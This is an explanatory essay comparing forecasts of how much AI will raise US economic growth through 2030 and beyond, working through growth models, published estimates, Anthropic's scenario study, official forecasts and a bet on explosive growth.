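Some economists and AI researchers expect AI to raise growth enormously within about a decade, while others expect a long wait or a modest gain. If growth clearly rises by 2030, the lag will have been about seven years, counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The lag for computers was 14 years even counting from the IBM PC, and the lags for steam and electricity were longer.

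### Why AI could spread faster

A factory owner in 1900 had to rebuild the factory to get the full benefit of electricity. Office workers can use AI on the computers they already have, because the expensive new equipment is in other companies' data centres. Within three and a half years of ChatGPT's release, Americans were using generative AI in 6.3 per cent of their work hours. Electricity supplied about 5 per cent of American factory power in 1899, 17 years after Edison's first power station. AI reached a similar share in about a fifth of that time, though the difference is smaller if we count from the machine-learning products of the early 2010s.

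The share is lower when measured by how much work people use AI for. Firms using AI employed 32 per cent of workers in late 2025, according to Census Bureau data cited in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute. The paper estimates that AI was in significant use for tasks making up 14 per cent of work, and that people used it about one time in ten when they did those tasks. By these estimates, people used AI for 0.14 × 0.10 = 1.4 per cent of the economy's work in mid-2026.

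Carollo and colleagues also cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times more efficient every year. The people using the models benefit much more slowly. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers one of 13 AI models or none. Each year of progress in the models cut task time by about 8 per cent.

### The argument for explosive growth

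Faster adoption would bring AI's benefits forward, but forecasts of 20 or 30 per cent growth a year usually assume that AI will also do research. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* describes how Tom Davidson expects this to happen. Once AI reaches human level, companies could run billions of virtual researchers to improve AI. Better AI would do better research, repeating the old feedback between population and ideas with computers in place of people. AI could soon automate nearly all cognitive work.

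Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make a similar argument about the whole economy. Normally, adding more and more machines brings smaller and smaller gains, because there are only so many people to use them. If AI can do people's jobs, firms can add workers as easily as they add machines:

output = technology × (machines and AI workers)^α

If α is 1, doubling the machines and AI workers doubles output. α is lower if production also needs things that firms can't make more of, such as land. Doubling the economy's inputs would also allow twice as much research. Korinek and colleagues use an estimate in which technology eventually rises in proportion to research effort to the power 1/3.1, or 0.32, so doubling research raises technology by 25 per cent.

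Today people do most of the work, so only capital can expand in this way. Capital's share of income, α, is about 0.4, so doubling capital and research multiplies output by 2^(0.4 + 0.32) = 1.65, which is too little to fund another doubling at the same pace. If AI could do all human work and α were 0.9, output would rise by a factor of 2^(0.9 + 0.32) = 2.3. Each doubling would then fund a faster one, so growth would keep speeding up. This happens whenever α is above 0.68.

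The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reports that Erdil and Besiroglu found the same threshold of 0.68. The foundation objects that their result depends on "a few mammoth assumptions" and stresses how sharply research productivity has fallen. The exponent of 0.32 already accounts for that fall. The assumption that AI and machines can do nearly everything is harder to defend. Erdil told Understanding AI that automating all remote jobs probably wouldn't cause explosive growth on its own, because most jobs also involve physical work.

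Some forecasts of growth from AI are very high. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that AI could push growth to 10 to 15 per cent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the coming decade could bring growth of 30 per cent a year or more. At 30 per cent, the economy would double every 2.6 years.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) quote both forecasts and an Anthropic researcher's advice to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. They take the phrase to mean growth of 100 per cent a year, but an economy growing at 15 per cent a year would also double twice in a decade.

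In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu points out that poorer countries have often achieved double-digit growth while catching up. This shows that an economy can build factories and infrastructure that fast, but those countries were mostly copying existing methods. The economist Matt Clancy, quoted by the think tank AEI, calculates that a decade of 20 per cent growth would contain about 90 years of technological progress, which he notes once took people from covered wagons to rockets.

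### How weak links limit the gain

Charles Jones's "weak links" argument, that the tasks left to people will hold growth back, is the main theoretical reason to expect less. Suppose the economy consists of two groups of tasks, each accounting for half of all costs, and people need both. Economists describe how easily one can replace the other with an elasticity of substitution. At 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use, making one group 10 per cent cheaper than before relative to the other raises its relative use by only about 5 per cent. Output is then

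output = 1 ÷ (0.5/x + 0.5/y)

where x and y are the amounts of each group of tasks that the economy performs, compared with today. The table shows what happens if AI increases x while workers stay where they are, so that y doesn't change.

| Amount of the automated tasks (today = 1) | Output (today = 1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 |

Making half of all tasks free only doubles output. Spread over 15 years, that is 4.7 per cent growth a year.

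The result depends on workers staying in place. If everyone whose tasks became free moved to the other group, y would double and output would quadruple, which is growth of 9.7 per cent a year over 15 years.

Growth also depends on how quickly automation happens. Doubling output in five years takes growth of 15 per cent a year, while the same doubling over a longer period takes less. The share of tasks that limits output can also shrink. In this example, output would be four times today's level if three quarters of tasks were free, and eight times if seven eighths were. If AI halved the remaining share every year, output would double every year. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes a recent model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

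### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas agree that AI's capabilities are growing very fast and that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth, but they think growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that they aren't making a forecast. Over 15 years, growth of 4.7 per cent a year would make people twice as rich, and growth of 16.6 per cent would make them ten times as rich. Moll and Imas suspect most people would predict much lower growth if they first considered these income levels.

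In their view, double-digit growth requires five assumptions to all hold at once. One is that automation spreads quickly through the whole economy. Merali's experiment shows why it might not. On analytical tasks, the best models working alone scored above 6 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for people without AI. People using AI scored about 4.35, however good their model was. To get the full benefit, firms would have to let AI do whole tasks and reorganise jobs around it. That could take years, as reorganising factories around electric motors did.

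They also think growth requires people to keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. In the example with two groups of tasks, a tenfold increase in the automated group cuts its share of spending from 50 to 9 per cent. Most spending then goes on things AI hasn't made cheaper, such as land, complicated hands-on work, and services people want from another person. Further progress in AI adds little to growth unless it makes those things cheaper too.

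People must also buy the extra output, and firms must invest enough to produce it. Demand could fall short if AI shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, who may spend less of it. In the most extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues consider, GDP in 2030 is 32 per cent higher than it would be without AI, but workers' total income is only 0.5 per cent higher. They assume that the extra output finds buyers. Their estimates do vary widely with investment, as the gain in GDP falls to 21 per cent if investors are slow to supply capital and rises to 43 per cent if they supply as much as firms want at the usual return.

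Moll and Imas's assumption that AI-driven cyberattacks won't destroy much economic value seems less important. An attack that shut down a tenth of the economy for a month would lower that year's output by about 0.8 per cent. Attacks would have to be huge or constant to cut growth from 15 per cent to 5 per cent, although fear of them could slow AI adoption.

The remaining assumption is that AI automates research and so makes technology improve explosively. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario suggests that a short burst of double-digit growth doesn't require this. In it, GDP grows by 15 per cent in the year to 2030, but faster research raises the level of technology by only 0.6 per cent, because research still depends on physical work and takes time to have an effect. Moll and Imas therefore go too far in saying that all five assumptions must hold, at least for a single year of such growth.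 Automated research matters much more for sustaining that growth.

### The bet on growth to 2033

In August 2026, Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 per cent above the highest level recorded up to a year earlier.

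Comparing GDP per person with its previous peak excludes recovery from a slump. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 90 and then rose to 104 within a year, growth would be nearly 16 per cent, but GDP per person would be only 4 per cent above the previous peak. The population figure counts only humans, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

At odds of four to one, the bet is fair if explosive growth has a 20 per cent chance, so Moll only has to think the chance is lower than that. Moll would still win if growth were 12 per cent a year until 2033, even though the 4 to 5 per cent baseline would have been badly wrong. MacAskill's side may think the chance is well above 20 per cent, because they would collect their winnings in a much richer world, where extra money would probably be worth less to them.

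### How the inputs determine ten-year estimates

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made one of the lowest well-known estimates of AI's effect. He calculated that AI would raise US total factor productivity (TFP) by about 0.7 per cent in total over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Merali used most of the same method and got about 20 per cent, or 1.8 per cent a year. Both multiply the share of work that AI affects by the gain on that work:

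| Input | Acemoglu | Merali |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Share of those that firms can profitably automate within ten years | about 23% | 100% |
| Gain on each task | 27% | 175.1% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% |
| Product of the four | 0.7% | 19.9% |

Merali's result is 28 times as large. Merali assumes that firms can profitably automate every exposed task, which raises the result by a factor of more than four, and uses a bigger gain on each task, which raises it by another factor of 6.5.

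Acemoglu's lower inputs reflect doubts about what AI can do. His first two inputs multiply to about 5 per cent of the economy. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, Acemoglu expects AI to do well on easy tasks, where it is clear whether the answer is right, but not on hard ones such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class, which depend much more on context. As AI takes over the easy tasks, workers move to the hard ones, where AI contributes little. His 27 per cent figure also comes from early studies of call centres and writing tasks, which used much weaker models than today's.

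Merali starts from the experiment's finding that people with AI earned 81.3 per cent more base pay per minute, mostly by finishing faster. If task times keep falling by 8 per cent a year, in five years a task will take 0.92^5 = 66 per cent as long as it does with AI now. Workers would then be 1.813 ÷ 0.66 = 2.75 times as productive as people without AI, a gain of 175 per cent. Merali uses this gain, from the middle of the decade, as the average for the whole decade.

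That figure can't go directly into Acemoglu's formula, because it measures extra output and the formula uses cost savings, which can't exceed 100 per cent. A worker who gets 175 per cent more done per minute spends 64 per cent less time on each task. With a saving of 64 per cent, the calculation becomes 0.199 × 0.64 × 0.57 = 7.3 per cent, which is still ten times Acemoglu's estimate but much less than 20 per cent.

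The experiment could overstate or understate AI's benefits. Its tasks took only 26 minutes on average, and AI brought no statistically significant gain on tasks that needed other software. But participants used a text chatbot with few tools, so today's AI agents might do considerably better.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues, including Jones, built a model of the US economy up to 2030 and ran it with three sets of assumptions about AI. The model includes the weak links, because AI in it can't do physical work and tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Without AI, the model economy grows by 2 per cent a year.

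| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 120% |
| Share of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The growth rates are changes in logarithms, so 15.4 per cent corresponds to ordinary growth of 16.6 per cent, which would be enough for MacAskill's side to win the bet.

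Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and they themselves chose the 2030 values for AI's abilities and use. The model is therefore most useful for working out how much AI would have to do to produce a given growth rate. Even with weak links, growth in the model can reach 15 per cent if AI's share of work rises from 1.4 to 30 per cent in three and a half years.

They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about how capable AI would become and how widely people would use it. The typical answers imply growth of 5.3 per cent in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. This is a measure of public opinion but weak evidence about growth, because most respondents have no special knowledge of AI.

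Anthropic sells AI, but it asked outside economists to comment and published some of their criticisms in *What will our economic future look like?* Some thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated what was already visible in the data. More than one economist thought the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress. Korinek and colleagues accept that their estimate of the gain from research is probably too low, because the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

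### Official forecasts and investors' expectations

In 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) added a small allowance for AI to its projections. Fortune (2026) reports that the CBO expects AI to make output 1 per cent higher in 2036 than it would otherwise be, adding about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects average GDP growth of 1.8 per cent a year from 2027 to 2036, partly because the labour force will grow slowly. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told Columbia Gorge News that he would assume a bigger boost from AI.

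Oxford Economics' central forecast in *The economic impact of AI* is that AI will raise US productivity by about 3.5 per cent over ten years, or 0.3 percentage points a year. Past general-purpose technologies raised productivity growth by more, adding 1 to 1.5 points a year for a decade or two, according to Chad Syverson's paper for the Economic Innovation Group. He adds that a rise of 5 to 10 points would be unprecedented for a whole economy.

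Technology companies are investing as if they expect much more. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) added up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The total rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. It is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027.

They assume that the companies expect to at least break even. In their model, the amount of equipment worth owning rises in proportion to productivity, so this much investment makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold. That would add a total of 5 percentage points to US GDP growth by 2030, or a little over 1 point a year. That total is plausible if the sector starts at about 3 per cent of GDP, since 3 × (2.7 − 1) = 5.1.

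Wachter and Wachter's highest estimate is 58 points by 2030, although the paper's introduction puts the top case at about 40. Both figures depend on further productivity jumps of the same size. They give another jump a 50 per cent chance in each of two years, which mainly reflects how little anyone knows. Current investment therefore supports the estimate of 5 points much better than the estimate of 58.

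Even the 5 points depend on the companies being right. AI investment is already a larger share of GDP than telecoms investment was at its late-1990s peak, and many telecoms investors lost their money. A company can also recover its investment by taking customers from competitors, which adds little to total output. The spending figures also include data centres abroad and Amazon's warehouses.

### What each view predicts for 2027–2030

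The table puts these views in terms of US growth over the next few years.

| View | Implied US growth, 2027–30 |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Less than 0.1 points a year from AI |
| CBO | About 2% a year, with 0.1 points from AI |
| Oxford Economics | About 0.3 points a year from AI |
| Wachter and Wachter, lowest case | A little over 1 point a year from AI |
| Moll and Imas | Perhaps 3.4% by 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial scenario | 5.4% in the year to 2030 |
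| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 15.4% in the year to 2030 |

Moll and Imas give no figure for 2030. The 3.4 per cent comes from assuming that growth starts at 2 per cent and rises steadily, fast enough for the economy to double in 15 years. Growth would be above 7 per cent by the end of that period. Amodei and Aschenbrenner didn't predict a rate for each year, but growth of 10 per cent or more by 2030 would require something close to the extreme scenario.

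Data on how much people use AI should separate these views sooner than growth figures will. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI's reach and use each follow an S-shaped curve from mid-2026 to 2030. Multiplying the two curves gives the share of the economy's work done with AI:

| | Mid-2026 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.4% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 4% |
| Substantial | 1.4% | 2.8% | 5.3% | 12% |
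| Extreme | 1.4% | 4.5% | 11.6% | 30% |

In the year to mid-2027, the share would rise by a little over a third in the modest scenario, double in the substantial one and more than triple in the extreme one. In the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, the share of work hours that AI saved rose by 42 per cent in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, and by 20 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026. That pace is closest to the modest scenario, but the survey could miss much of the work that AI agents do alone, which accounts for most of the increase in the faster scenarios.

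Smaller effects would take longer to detect in growth figures. Given how much US productivity growth varies, the substantial scenario's 3.4-point rise would take about a year and a half to detect. The 1.4-point rise that Moll and Imas's baseline implies for 2030 would take about eight years, and the modest scenario's 0.4-point rise would take about a century. Slow measured growth until 2030 would therefore be strong evidence against the extreme scenario but hardly any evidence against a modest effect. Syverson also thinks the productivity J-curve could hide some of AI's benefits for more than a decade, which would make slow growth even weaker evidence against a modest effect.
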